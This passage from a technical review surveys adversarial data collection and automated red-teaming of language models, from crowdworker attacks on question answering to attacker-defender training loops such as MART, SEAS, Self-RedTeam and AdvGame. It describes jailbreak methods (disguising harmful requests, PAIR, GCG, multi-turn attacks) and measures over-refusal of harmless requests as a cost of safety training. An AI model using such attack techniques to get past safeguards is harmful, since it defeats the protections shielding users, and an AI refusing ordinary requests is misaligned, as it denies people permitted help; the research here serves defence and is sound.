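The first column shows that the stronger the model the workers attacked, the worse RoBERTa did on ordinary SQuAD questions after training on the workers' questions, with a loss of almost 11 points in the last row. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that workers facing a stronger model write questions less like ordinary ones. Mixing in ordinary data removed the loss. RoBERTa scored 86.3 on SQuAD after training on all the ordinary data alone, and between 86.5 and 86.7 when any one of the three adversarial sets was added.

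Different people wrote the SQuAD questions years earlier, so some of the differences in the table may come from the workers and their instructions rather than from the attacked model.

### A randomized comparison

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed that weakness by randomly assigning workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a similar language model), and the third wrote questions with no model present. All three saw the same pool of 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage. Everyone earned a base of $0.75 per passage, and the attackers earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000, and 741 people wrote over 150,000 questions.

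From these, Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of about 11,300 questions for the BERT comparison. If $k$ of an attacker's five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, the first set contained those $k$. The second contained $k$ questions picked at random from all five, and the third contained $k$ questions on the same passage from the group with no model. The first set is a sample from $P_{\text{kept}}$ and the second is close to a sample from $P_{\text{written}}$, so the design separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the successes.

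The scores below are the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that exactly match the correct one. The last column is the unweighted average of its scores on 12 outside datasets, which range from trivia and news to biomedical questions.

| RoBERTa trained on | Attacks on BERT, same study | Bartolo's attacks on RoBERTa | Average of 12 outside collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written with no model | 42.9 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
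| Attackers' questions, random sample | 48.0 | 21.3 | 42.6 |
| Attackers' questions, successes only | 49.2 | 21.9 | 38.0 |

Training on adversarial data improved results on attacks, including those other people had written against another model, but it mostly hurt results on the outside collections. The losses were larger for BERT. Training it on ordinary questions gave significantly better results than training it on adversarial ones on 9 of the 12 collections, by more than 10 points on six of them. The main exception was DROP, where RoBERTa scored 24.4 after ordinary training and 34.1 after training on successful attacks. But DROP's makers had also used a model in the loop, so DROP is itself partly adversarial.

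Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the process of trying to fool a model may matter more than whether the attempt succeeds. That fits the gains, which are nearly as large with the random sample as with the successes. The losses fit less well, because in all three models most of the drop comes from keeping only the successes. Switching from ordinary questions to a random sample of the attackers' questions lowers RoBERTa's outside average by 1.3 points, and keeping only the successes lowers it by another 4.6. With the same two changes, BERT's average falls from 33.2 to 30.2 and then to 23.4, and ELECTRA's falls from 35.9 to 34.5 and then to 29.5.

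One reason selection would hurt is that it skews the questions. BERT was good at questions about dates and names, so workers asked fewer of them. "When" questions made up 13% of a held-out sample of ordinary questions, 9% of a random sample of the workers' questions and 4% of their successful ones. Another reason may be the workers' own mistakes, which can be counted as successes, as they were in Adversarial NLI. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, which call for different remedies.

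Mixing in ordinary data helped less here than Bartolo's result suggested. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the outside collections when it trained only on the 23,100 questions used to build the original models. Adding the ordinary questions raised this to 47.7 and adding the attackers' random sample raised it to 47.0, but adding the 11,300 successful attacks lowered it to 42.2. All four versions scored within a point of each other on held-out questions from the original collection. The ordinary data seems to have protected performance on questions of the same kind, which is all that Bartolo and colleagues measured with SQuAD.

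### Twenty rounds instead of one

Kaushik's attackers worked against models that never changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that this was the problem. Attackers can keep using the same few tricks against a fixed model, but they have to find new ones if it is retrained after every round. Over many rounds, their attacks might come to cover most of the task.

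Running many rounds at full scale would have taken years, so they shrank the task instead. They chose ten paragraphs from old books, among them a biography of Faraday and an account of yellow fever experiments, and had workers write sentences that either did or did not follow from a paragraph. There were three arms:

- **No model:** workers wrote sentences without seeing any predictions.
- **Fixed model:** workers tried to fool a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout.
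- **Updated model:** workers started with the same RoBERTa, which was retrained after each round on everything collected in that arm so far.

Each arm collected 11,000 sentences over 20 rounds of 550. At least three other workers labelled each sentence, and dropping the sentences without strong agreement left between 6,900 and 7,700 per arm. No worker could take part in more than one arm.

For the final test, three of the authors wrote 680 items about the same ten paragraphs, and five outside researchers wrote another 320, all without a model in the loop. Twenty-one unclear items were removed based on crowdworkers' labels.

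The model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate for the first four rounds. It then lost its lead as its accuracy levelled off and the models trained on adversarial data kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the updated-model arm made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. People scored 93.2%, and the best model from the updated-model arm reached 84.4%, which implies roughly 79% for ordinary data.

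Wallace and colleagues checked these differences with McNemar's test. It ignores items that two models both get right or both get wrong. If only the first model is right on $b$ items and only the second on $c$, the usual statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

which is large when the disagreements favour one model too heavily to be chance. The updated arm beat ordinary data at $p<0.01$ and the fixed arm at $p<0.05$, and the fixed arm beat ordinary data at $p<0.05$. These values cover the luck of which test items the authors happened to write. They don't cover the luck of which hundred or so workers joined each arm, and each arm ran only once. That matters because, in the fixed arm, the workers' success rate moved up and down between rounds even though the model was the same, which Wallace and colleagues put down to differences between workers.

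### Were the later attacks more varied?

Wallace and colleagues attribute the result to more varied and complex data with fewer clues that give away the answer. They cut the three sets to the same number of sentences before comparing them.

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
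| Similarity to the nearest other sentence | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy without reading the paragraph | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

The first two rows are weaker evidence of variety than the third, because the updated arm's sentences are 20% longer than the ordinary ones, and longer sentences contain more different words even if the writers are no more inventive. The third row shows that the fixed arm is slightly more repetitive than ordinary writing, as one would expect if workers kept reusing a trick that worked. Sentence structure grew more complex from round to round in the updated arm but stayed about the same in the other two.

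The last row measures how much writers' habits give away the answer, a problem also seen in Adversarial NLI. The data from both adversarial arms contains fewer of these giveaways, and updating the model made no further difference. Many remain, since accuracy is still almost 70% on a two-way choice, where random guessing would get 50%.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Kaushik and colleagues found that adversarial data hurts performance on ordinary inputs, while Wallace and colleagues found that it helps. The number of rounds could explain the difference, since ordinary data also gave better results in Wallace's early rounds. But the studies differ in several other ways that would push the results in the same direction.

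| | Kaushik and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1 | 20 |
| Passages behind the training data | about 3,400 (BERT comparison) | 10 |
| Training examples per passage | about 3 | about 700 |
| Labels checked by other people | about 20% | all |
| Failed attacks in the training data | only in the random sample | yes |
| Main test | other collections, other passages | new items, same ten passages |

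Wallace and colleagues trained on every verified sentence, whether or not it had fooled the model, so their adversarial arms correspond to Kaushik's random sample. With that sample, RoBERTa's deficit after one round was only 1.3 points. A long run therefore had only a small disadvantage to overcome, and nobody has shown that 20 rounds of training on successful attacks alone would overcome the larger deficit that such training produces after one round.

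The fixed arm helps separate the effect of the number of rounds from that of the amount of data. Its model never changed, so it was in effect one very long round of attack, and its data still beat ordinary data in the end. Part of the benefit must therefore come from having many checked adversarial examples per passage. Updating the model added to that benefit. ALBERT, another language model that had no part in the collection, reached 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the fixed arm's and 85.8% with the updated arm's. By that measure, a bit over half of the gain required no retraining between rounds. ALBERT's total gain was smaller than RoBERTa's, with about 16% fewer errors instead of 26%, so some of what the workers found was specific to the model they were attacking.

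The tests differ most. Wallace and colleagues also scored their final models on two outside inference tests, MNLI's out-of-genre portion and HANS, which contains sentences built to catch models that rely on shared words. All three arms scored about the same as each other and as the model they had started from. Twenty rounds had made RoBERTa better at reading ten paragraphs but had no visible effect on either outside test. The long run therefore does not support the idea that adversarial data helps with unfamiliar material, which was Kaushik's question.

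More rounds may also stop helping eventually. Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 because accuracy on their validation data was levelling off. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, prove for a simplified model of the loop that alternating between collecting data and fitting a model improves performance at first but can stall after only three rounds. Such an early stall isn't inevitable, since Wallace's updated arm was still improving well after its third round, but the theorem means a developer can't assume that another round will help.

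Adversarial data seems to be a poor choice for a short run but a good one for a long run on a narrow task, provided that people check the labels. The evidence for long runs comes from one experiment on ten paragraphs, and the researchers wrote most of the test themselves.

### What carries over to dialogue models

A question-answering system is meant for people who are not trying to fool it. A dialogue model also has to withstand people who are, so Kaushik's gains on other people's attacks matter more for dialogue than they did in the original study. However, the people who wrote those attacks had never seen the retrained model, while a new attacker can target it directly.

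For a dialogue model, the inputs that no attacker wrote are mostly harmless requests, and worse performance on them means over-refusal. In the experiment described earlier, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused many harmless borderline requests even though most of its training mix was ordinary conversation. The finding that mixed-in data preserves performance only on similar inputs may explain this result. Ordinary conversation contains few requests that look dangerous but aren't, so it may have done little to teach the model the difference. If so, developers should include harmless borderline requests in the training mix and test on them too.

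There seems to be no direct replication of either study with a current chat model and human attackers, though *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) comes near. It argues that current methods train on datasets too small to cover the variety of natural language, which leaves models open to tricks as simple as translating a request or putting it in the past tense. It proposes replacing the fixed dataset with a generative model that keeps producing new harmful prompts. This supports the worry about narrow data, but the inputs on which the trained models fail are still attacks.

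*Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result closer to Bartolo's. A machine attacker alters images to mislead models that read both pictures and text. Training on the altered images over several iterations raised one model's score on the visual benchmark VStar by 7.56 points. The images also helped models from other families, and the gains were generally larger than those from training on clean data. Safety papers often leave out this important comparison with clean data.

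*Loyal Agents* (2026) trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, to protect its user's interests against opponents who know things it doesn't. After training, the model scored higher on all four ordinary benchmarks tested, including school mathematics problems (from 88.9% to 92.6%) and choosing the right ending for a story (from 61.6% to 63.9%). This is evidence against a large general loss of ability, though it comes from one model and one training run. The paper has no comparison model trained for as long on ordinary data, so it can't show that the attacks caused the improvement.

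Human attackers would find it hard to reproduce, for dialogue, the conditions under which adversarial data did best. Wallace and colleagues needed around 700 checked sentences for each paragraph, at about twice the price of ordinary ones, and a dialogue model has no fixed list of paragraphs. Skilled attackers are also slow, and Romero Diaz and colleagues, working alone, took an average of 25 minutes to produce each question that fooled their model.

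## How a model takes over the attacking

A language model can write attacks far faster than people can. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a model write half a million questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to find the offensive replies. Later designs differ mainly in how closely they tie the attacker to the defender, ranging from a defender that never changes to a single model that plays both roles and learns from both at every training step.

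### One model writes questions for another

The defender was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, and the attacker was Gopher with different instructions. For the judge, Perez and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Gopher on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, the conversations in which Xu's crowdworkers had provoked chatbots. It estimated the probability $r$ that a reply was offensive. They compared four attackers:

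1. The first simply continued a list of questions to ask someone. Of its 500,000 questions, 3.7% drew an offensive reply.
2. The second did the same with five of those questions in its prompt as examples. The chance of picking a question was proportional to $e^{10r}$, which strongly favoured the ones that had worked.
3. The third was a copy of Gopher fine-tuned on the questions that had worked.
4. The fourth started as the third and learned further by reinforcement learning, with a reward of $-\log(1-r)$, which rises steeply as $r$ approaches 1.

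Reinforcement learning can push an attacker towards a single question that earns a high reward. To counter this, Perez and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the third attacker's word probabilities:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

$L_{\text{reward}}$ falls as the attacker's reward rises, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the attacker's probabilities have moved. With $\alpha = 0.3$, over 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned that it worked well to ask what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the questions were about as effective and as varied as the ones people had written for Bot-Adversarial Dialogue.

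The attacking models also found weaknesses that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most likely to make a reply offensive, 37 never appear in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. The crowdworkers relied more on offensive questions, which made up 36% of theirs and at most 19% of those from the attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

Perez and colleagues found failures in the chatbot but did not retrain it. They suggested training the attacker and defender jointly as future work.

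### An attacker that starts afresh each time

A year earlier, in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had trained an attacker and a defender against each other for a different task. The defender was a discriminator, a classifier that tells human replies from machine-written ones, which developers could use to score chatbots automatically. The attacker was DialoGPT, a dialogue model trained on Reddit conversations. This set-up needs no separate judge because everything the attacker writes is machine-written, so any reply that the discriminator classifies as human is a successful attack.

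In the attack phase, the attacker wrote several replies to the same conversation. Each reply's reward was the discriminator's score for it minus the group's average score, so training favoured the most convincing replies. The phase ended when the discriminator's accuracy fell below a threshold or training reached a step limit. In the defence phase, the discriminator trained on attacks from all phases so far, until it was accurate on each phase's attacks separately.

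Gao and colleagues then reset the attacker to its original parameters. Early attackers often fooled the discriminator with ungrammatical text, and an attacker that had learned to write that way was hard to train back to fluent replies. An attacker that starts afresh against a stronger discriminator is more likely to find fluent replies that fool it.

Mode collapse appeared here too. The attacker found replies that fooled the discriminator in almost any conversation. Gao and colleagues therefore added a second classifier, trained to tell real replies from randomly chosen ones, so that the attacker also had to respond to what the other person had said. They varied the randomness of the attacker's word choice as well.

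After about 30 turns of the game, the discriminator's accuracy stayed above 75% on all the attacks so far. A version that kept training the same attacker and used only the latest attacks did much worse, because the discriminator lost the ability to handle earlier ones. That version removed both the attacker reset and the stored attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. On replies sampled from GPT-3, which had no part in training, the discriminator trained with the full method scored 62.6%, compared with 46.0% for one trained on a fixed dataset. Those replies were not generated to fool the discriminator, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle a new attacker.

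### Separate rounds with a safety judge

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) applied the loop to harmful requests. The attacker and defender both started as LLaMA 65B, a Meta model fine-tuned to follow instructions but with little safety training. People wrote about 2,400 harmful prompts, and 1,700 of them were used for training. The judges were two reward models, trained to predict people's ratings of an answer. One scored safety and the other helpfulness.

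In each round, the attacker received prompts that had worked before and wrote similar ones, which the defender answered. When the safety score was low, the old prompt and the new one became a training pair for the attacker. When both scores were high, the new prompt and the defender's answer became a training pair for the defender.

The defender trained mostly on attacks it had already withstood, and only the attacker trained on the attacks that beat it. This saves the work of writing correct answers, but the defender may not learn directly from those attacks. Ge and colleagues partly made up for this in two rounds when good answers were scarce. In the first round, they added a safety instruction to the prompt to get safer answers, and in the last round, they sampled several answers per prompt.

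Over four rounds, the share of answers that the safety model marked as unsafe fell from 31.4% to 4.8% on held-out prompts of the same kinds, and from 26.7% to 6.9% on a set of attacks collected by Anthropic. Human annotators found a smaller drop on the held-out prompts, from 17.2% to 8.0%, and marked 5.6% of GPT-4's answers as unsafe. Helpfulness was 3–4% lower after the fourth round than after the first on Ge's own test, but barely changed on AlpacaEval, a public test of instruction following.

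Retraining the attacker seems to have helped. When Ge and colleagues used an attacker that was only shown examples and never retrained, its attacks worked least often and the defender improved least. The only result they report on variety is that an attacker given three examples at a time wrote less varied prompts than one given a single example.

The trained attacker also became less effective, with a success rate of 29.7% in the first round, then 31.9%, 20.3% and finally 10.2%. Ge and colleagues stopped there because there were too few failed answers for another round of training. The falling rate could mean that the defender had become robust, or that the attacker had stopped producing new kinds of attack.

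### A stronger attacker gives a different picture

In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2024) made the attacker learn from its failures as well as its successes. The attacker and defender both started as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. In each of three rounds, the attacker received 5,000 seeds, each containing three harmful prompts of the same type. It wrote five attacks per seed, and the defender answered each attack five times, which gave 125,000 answers per round. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

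Both models then trained on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. The method is called direct preference optimization (DPO), and its loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $w$ is the preferred text and $l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ gives those under the previous round's version. $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to departures from the old version. The loss falls as $w$ gains probability relative to $l$. For the attacker, $x$ is a seed, $w$ is an attack that worked and $l$ is one that failed. For the defender, $x$ is an attack, $w$ is a safe answer to it and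 $l$ is an unsafe one.

The defender can therefore learn from attacks that succeed against it, which MART mostly did not allow. But when an attack succeeds all five times, there is no safe answer to prefer, so training still excludes the most reliable attacks.

On Diao's own test prompts, attack success fell from 62.2% to 7.0%, below GPT-4's 15.5%. On Anthropic's attacks, it fell from 20.4% to 2.5%. Diao and colleagues report that general ability held up after they mixed thousands of ordinary examples into each round. They also report that the attacks were varied, which they measured by comparing numerical representations of the sentences' meaning. When they reran MART for two rounds, attack success on their test was 32.9%, compared with 11.0% for their own method at the same stage. However, they used the version of MART with three examples per prompt, which Ge and colleagues had found weaker.

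The most informative result comes from pairing every attacker with every defender. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attacker | Original defender | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 54.9 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| After round 1 | 88.2 | 59.0 | 14.6 | 7.1 |
| After round 2 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 51.5 | 24.9 |
| After round 3 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 92.9 | 74.0 |

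Each row falls from left to right, except for a small rise in the last row after round 1, so later defenders mostly resist a given attacker better. The first attacker's success rate keeps falling even though its attacks train the defender only in round 1, so the forgetting that Gao and colleagues saw did not occur within three rounds. But each column rises from top to bottom, and by the end the newest attacker still beats the newest defender 74% of the time. The same defender fails on only 7% of the fixed test prompts. MART's falling rates may therefore be due as much to a weak attacker as to a strong defender.

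### One model in both roles

When training runs in rounds, each side faces an unchanging opponent for thousands of attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method that shortens the round to a single training step and uses one model as both attacker and defender.

The attacker rewrites each request it receives, trying to make harmful requests harder to recognise as harmful and harmless ones look dangerous while staying harmless. The same model, now instructed to act as defender, answers the rewritten request. In each role it first writes out its reasoning, which is hidden from the other role and the judge. Half of the requests go to the defender unchanged, so that it also trains on plain ones.

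The judge, a classifier called WildGuard, decides whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. With $h$ as the reward for harmlessness and $f$ as the reward for refusing only when appropriate, the defender earns:

| Request | Response | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful answer | $-h-f$ |
| Harmful | Harmless answer without refusing | $h-f$ |
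| Harmful | Refusal | $h+f$ |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | $h+f$ |
| Harmless | Refusal | $h-f$ |

The attacker's reward from the game is the same number with its sign reversed, so the game is zero-sum. Separately, both roles earn a reward for keeping their reasoning and answer in the required format, and the attacker earns another if a harmful request is still harmful after rewriting and a harmless one still harmless. This last reward prevents a kind of cheating that GPT-Red's developers handle by automatically rejecting invalid attacks.

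At each step, the model plays a batch of games, and Liu and colleagues update its parameters using the rewards from both roles. They scale the rewards separately for each role, which they found important because the two roles pull the shared parameters in opposite directions. To preserve the model's ordinary conversation, they can also train it on 30,000 answers, mostly to harmless requests, that it wrote before adversarial training.

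### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues motivate self-play with a theorem. Write $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ for the attacker's and defender's policies, and $V(\pi_A,\pi_D)$ for the defender's average reward when the two meet. A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)$ from which neither side can gain by changing its own policy alone. The theorem states that the equilibrium defender answers every possible prompt safely, under these conditions:

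- the game is zero-sum;
- an unsafe response earns exactly $-1$ and a safe one at least 0;
- the attacker may send any prompt, including the same one every time;
- the defender may refuse everything, and doing so never earns less than 0.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt $y_0$. An attacker that always sends $y_0$ would limit the defender's reward to $-1$, and the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so $V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*) \le -1$. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so the pair is not an equilibrium.

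"Safe" means safe according to the reward model. The proof also assumes one fixed response per prompt, but language models usually sample from many. With sampling, the same argument shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. If safe answers earn up to 1, unsafe ones could make up as much as half the responses to some prompts.

The reward used in training meets the last condition only if $h \ge f$, since refusing a harmless request earns $h-f$. The two extra rewards are also outside the zero-sum game, so Liu and colleagues treat them as limits on the policies each side may use. Under one of these limits, the defender may not refuse harmless requests, which rules out the defender the proof relies on, one that refuses everything. A repaired proof could use a defender that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones safely, but it would have to assume that such a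 defender is available.

Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training reaches one. The theorem is therefore a reason to try self-play, but it does not prove anything about a particular trained model.

### Does playing both sides help?

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tested three of them, all from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, against attack methods that adapt to the defender. PAIR, in which a model repeatedly rewrites a request based on the defender's answers, succeeded 39–51% less often after training. On the largest model, its success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. AutoDAN, which automatically searches for effective prompts, succeeded 13–40% less often.

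X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns, still succeeded on 62–80% of goals, down from 76–88%. The test had only 50 goals, so the drop from 88% to 80% against the 7-billion-parameter model is a difference of four goals. Self-RedTeam's games last a single turn, so its defender was never trained against multi-turn attacks. During training, the defender gave harmless responses to its own attacker nearly 100% of the time.

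To see what self-play added, Liu and colleagues also trained a defender by reinforcement learning without a learning attacker. The table shows the largest model's results in percent. The first three columns are attack success rates on fixed sets of attacks. The fourth is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered, and AlpacaEval is the share of comparisons it won against GPT-4o.

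| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 74.2 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender only | 9.4 | 51.4 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 5.4 | 27.2 | 4.6 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Defender only, plus own earlier answers | 12.2 | 50.5 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, plus own earlier answers | 8.0 | 37.2 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 38.1 |
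| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 4.7 | 30.8 | 3.1 | 94.8 | 37.7 |

Self-play produced a safer defender in both matched pairs, but it also raised over-refusal by 2–3 points. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of an attacker that learns. All the training requests were plain until the attacker rewrote them, so the defender-only model apparently never saw a disguised request. Disguised requests from any reasonable source might have closed part of the gap. Self-play also trained on about 50% more samples.

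The matching experiment trained only the attacker and kept the defender fixed. The attacks became increasingly alike, and GPT-4o classified 86.3% of them as using the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6. Self-play attacks were also 17.8% more diverse when measured by how similar their sentences were in meaning. Wallace and colleagues had expected human attackers to produce more diverse attacks, too, when the model they face is repeatedly retrained.

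It's less clear that the more varied attacks produced the better defender. Self-play without hidden reasoning produced the least varied attacks, yet in the table its defender does better than the final method on all three sets of attacks. Hidden reasoning mattered more for over-refusal. Without it, Llama 3.1 8B answered 52.8% of the harmless requests, compared with 93.6% for the final method.

### Two models whose goals are not exact opposites

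Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, also update the attacker and the defender at every step, but use a separate model for each. They argue that any model able to write harmful attacks when asked is therefore an unsafe defender. A later section discusses this objection to shared weights. They also reject the zero-sum game.

Their reason is that a pure opponent wins whenever the defender does badly. An attack that makes the defender produce gibberish would count as a success, since gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good way to turn down a harmful request. The attacker could settle for that and never look for real weaknesses. In their game, called AdvGame, the attacker instead wants the defender to mistake one kind of request for the other. The defender should comply with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering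 safe, related information. The attacker wants it to do the reverse, so gibberish helps neither side.

One training step works as follows:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a request.
2. The defender writes two answers to each version.
3. A language model acting as judge checks that each version keeps the meaning of the original, then picks the better answer to each.
4. The judge compares the two versions by those better answers, so the attacker has to beat the defender at its best.
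5. Both models train on the resulting preferences with the DPO loss that SEAS also used.

Paulus and colleagues have the judge compare answers because language models are better at choosing between two texts than at scoring one text consistently. Each model's texts come from a copy that is a running average of its recent versions, which smooths out sudden changes.

They prove that their game has exactly one equilibrium if each side can set the probability of every text freely and is penalized for moving away from its starting model. Unlike Liu's result, this one does not address whether the equilibrium defender is safe.

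On Qwen2.5 7B, AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam against attacks in readable language. The PAIR attack succeeded on 7.2% of goals against the AdvGame model, compared with 37.2% for Self-RedTeam and 45.0% for the original model. AdvGame had no advantage against GCG, which uses the model's gradients to find strings of characters that are often unreadable (25.3%, compared with 23.4% for Self-RedTeam). Paulus and colleagues had designed AdvGame only for readable attacks.

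The comparison with Self-RedTeam is uneven because AdvGame used more computation and a judge more than four times as large. AdvGame took up to 768 processor-hours (16 processors for up to 48 hours), while Self-RedTeam typically needed 8 to 16 on the same type of processor. AdvGame made Llama 3.1 8B safer, but also more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked suspicious. The model answered 69.9% of them, down from 98.8% before training, although it improved from 84.4% to 88.0% on another over-refusal test.

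Paulus and colleagues also changed one part of AdvGame at a time, which provides the comparison missing from Liu's experiment. The fixed attacker in the third row still rewrites requests, but it was trained only to follow the required format, not to attack more effectively. The figures are attack success rates on Qwen2.5 7B. DAN is a set of jailbreaks collected from the public.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
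|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| With a fixed attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| With a judge that scores one answer at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Without running averages | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

On WildJailbreak, a fixed attacker produced 53 of the 61 points of improvement, and on HarmBench it did almost as well as a trained one. Training the attacker helped, but it made less difference than the kind of judge or the running averages. These tests contain only prepared attacks, so training the attacker might help more against opponents that adapt to the finished defender, as SEAS's newest attacker did.

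### The designs side by side

Only Gao and colleagues kept every earlier attack for later training. The others relied on new attacks to keep old weaknesses covered.

| Design | Weights | When the models update | Earlier attacks in the defender's training | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Same starting model, separate copies when the attacker trains | Attacker only | None, as the defender never trains | Classifier trained on people's labels |
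| Gao and colleagues | Separate | In alternating phases, with the attacker reset | Kept from all phases | None needed |
| Ge and colleagues | Separate | Both after each of four rounds | Discarded | Two reward models, for safety and helpfulness |
| Diao and colleagues | Separate | Both after each of three rounds | Discarded | Classifier with a safe or unsafe label |
| Liu and colleagues | Shared | Both roles at every step | Discarded | Classifier with three yes-or-no labels |
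| Paulus and colleagues | Separate | Both at every step | Discarded | Language model comparing pairs |

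## Why the set of attacks narrows

A defender that trains only on new attacks depends on the attacker to keep producing different kinds. Several of the attackers described so far stopped doing so, including the one that put the word "invisible" into 78% of its questions. Selecting attacks that succeed is enough to cause this, even if nothing goes wrong in training, and a short calculation shows how quickly the attacks can narrow.

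### Selection alone

Suppose one kind of attack succeeds 35% of the time and all the attacker's other kinds succeed 21% of the time. The first kind makes up 10% of what the attacker writes. After each round, the developers retrain the attacker so that it writes each kind in proportion to that kind's share of the successes. If $p_t$ is the first kind's share in round $t$, then

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{0.35\,p_t}{0.35\,p_t + 0.21\,(1-p_t)}$$

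The odds are easier to follow than the share. They start at 1 to 9, and each round multiplies them by $0.35/0.21$, or about 1.67.

| Rounds of retraining | Share of the first kind | Success rate of all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 23% |
| 3 | 34% | 26% |
| 5 | 59% | 29% |
| 10 | 95% | 34% |

This is the earlier formula for $P_{\text{kept}}$ applied repeatedly, with the attacks that survive one round determining what the attacker writes in the next. A developer who watches only the last column sees an attacker that keeps improving. The other kinds of attack still work 21% of the time, but after ten rounds they make up only 5% of the attacks, so the defender gets little training against them even though outsiders can still use them.

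This idealized calculation assumes that the success rates never change, that no new kinds of attack appear, and that retraining reproduces the successful attacks in exactly their proportions. The two success rates, however, come from *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), which measured them midway through an experiment, one for attacks that began with the most common four words and one for all the others. The most common opening accounted for 7–16% of attacks in iterations 7 to 11 and 83–88% in iterations 21 to 24. That is close to the pace in the table, although the most common opening could change from one iteration to the next.

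Under these assumptions, even a slightly higher success rate eventually makes one kind of attack dominant. With success rates of 22% and 21%, the first kind would need about 47 rounds to reach half of all attacks, compared with between four and five in the example. With equal rates, the shares would not change.

### How GRPO weights each attack

Many attackers now learn by group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. The attacker writes a group of $G$ attacks for the same goal, and attack $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, here 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

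$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma_r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

$A_i$ is the attack's advantage. Training raises the probability of attacks with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of attacks with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. In a group of 16 attacks with one success, the mean $\bar r$ is $1/16 = 0.0625$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_r$ is 0.242, so the successful attack has an advantage of $(1-0.0625)/0.242 = +3.87$ and each failed attack has an advantage of $(0-0.0625)/0.242 = -0.26$.

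| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
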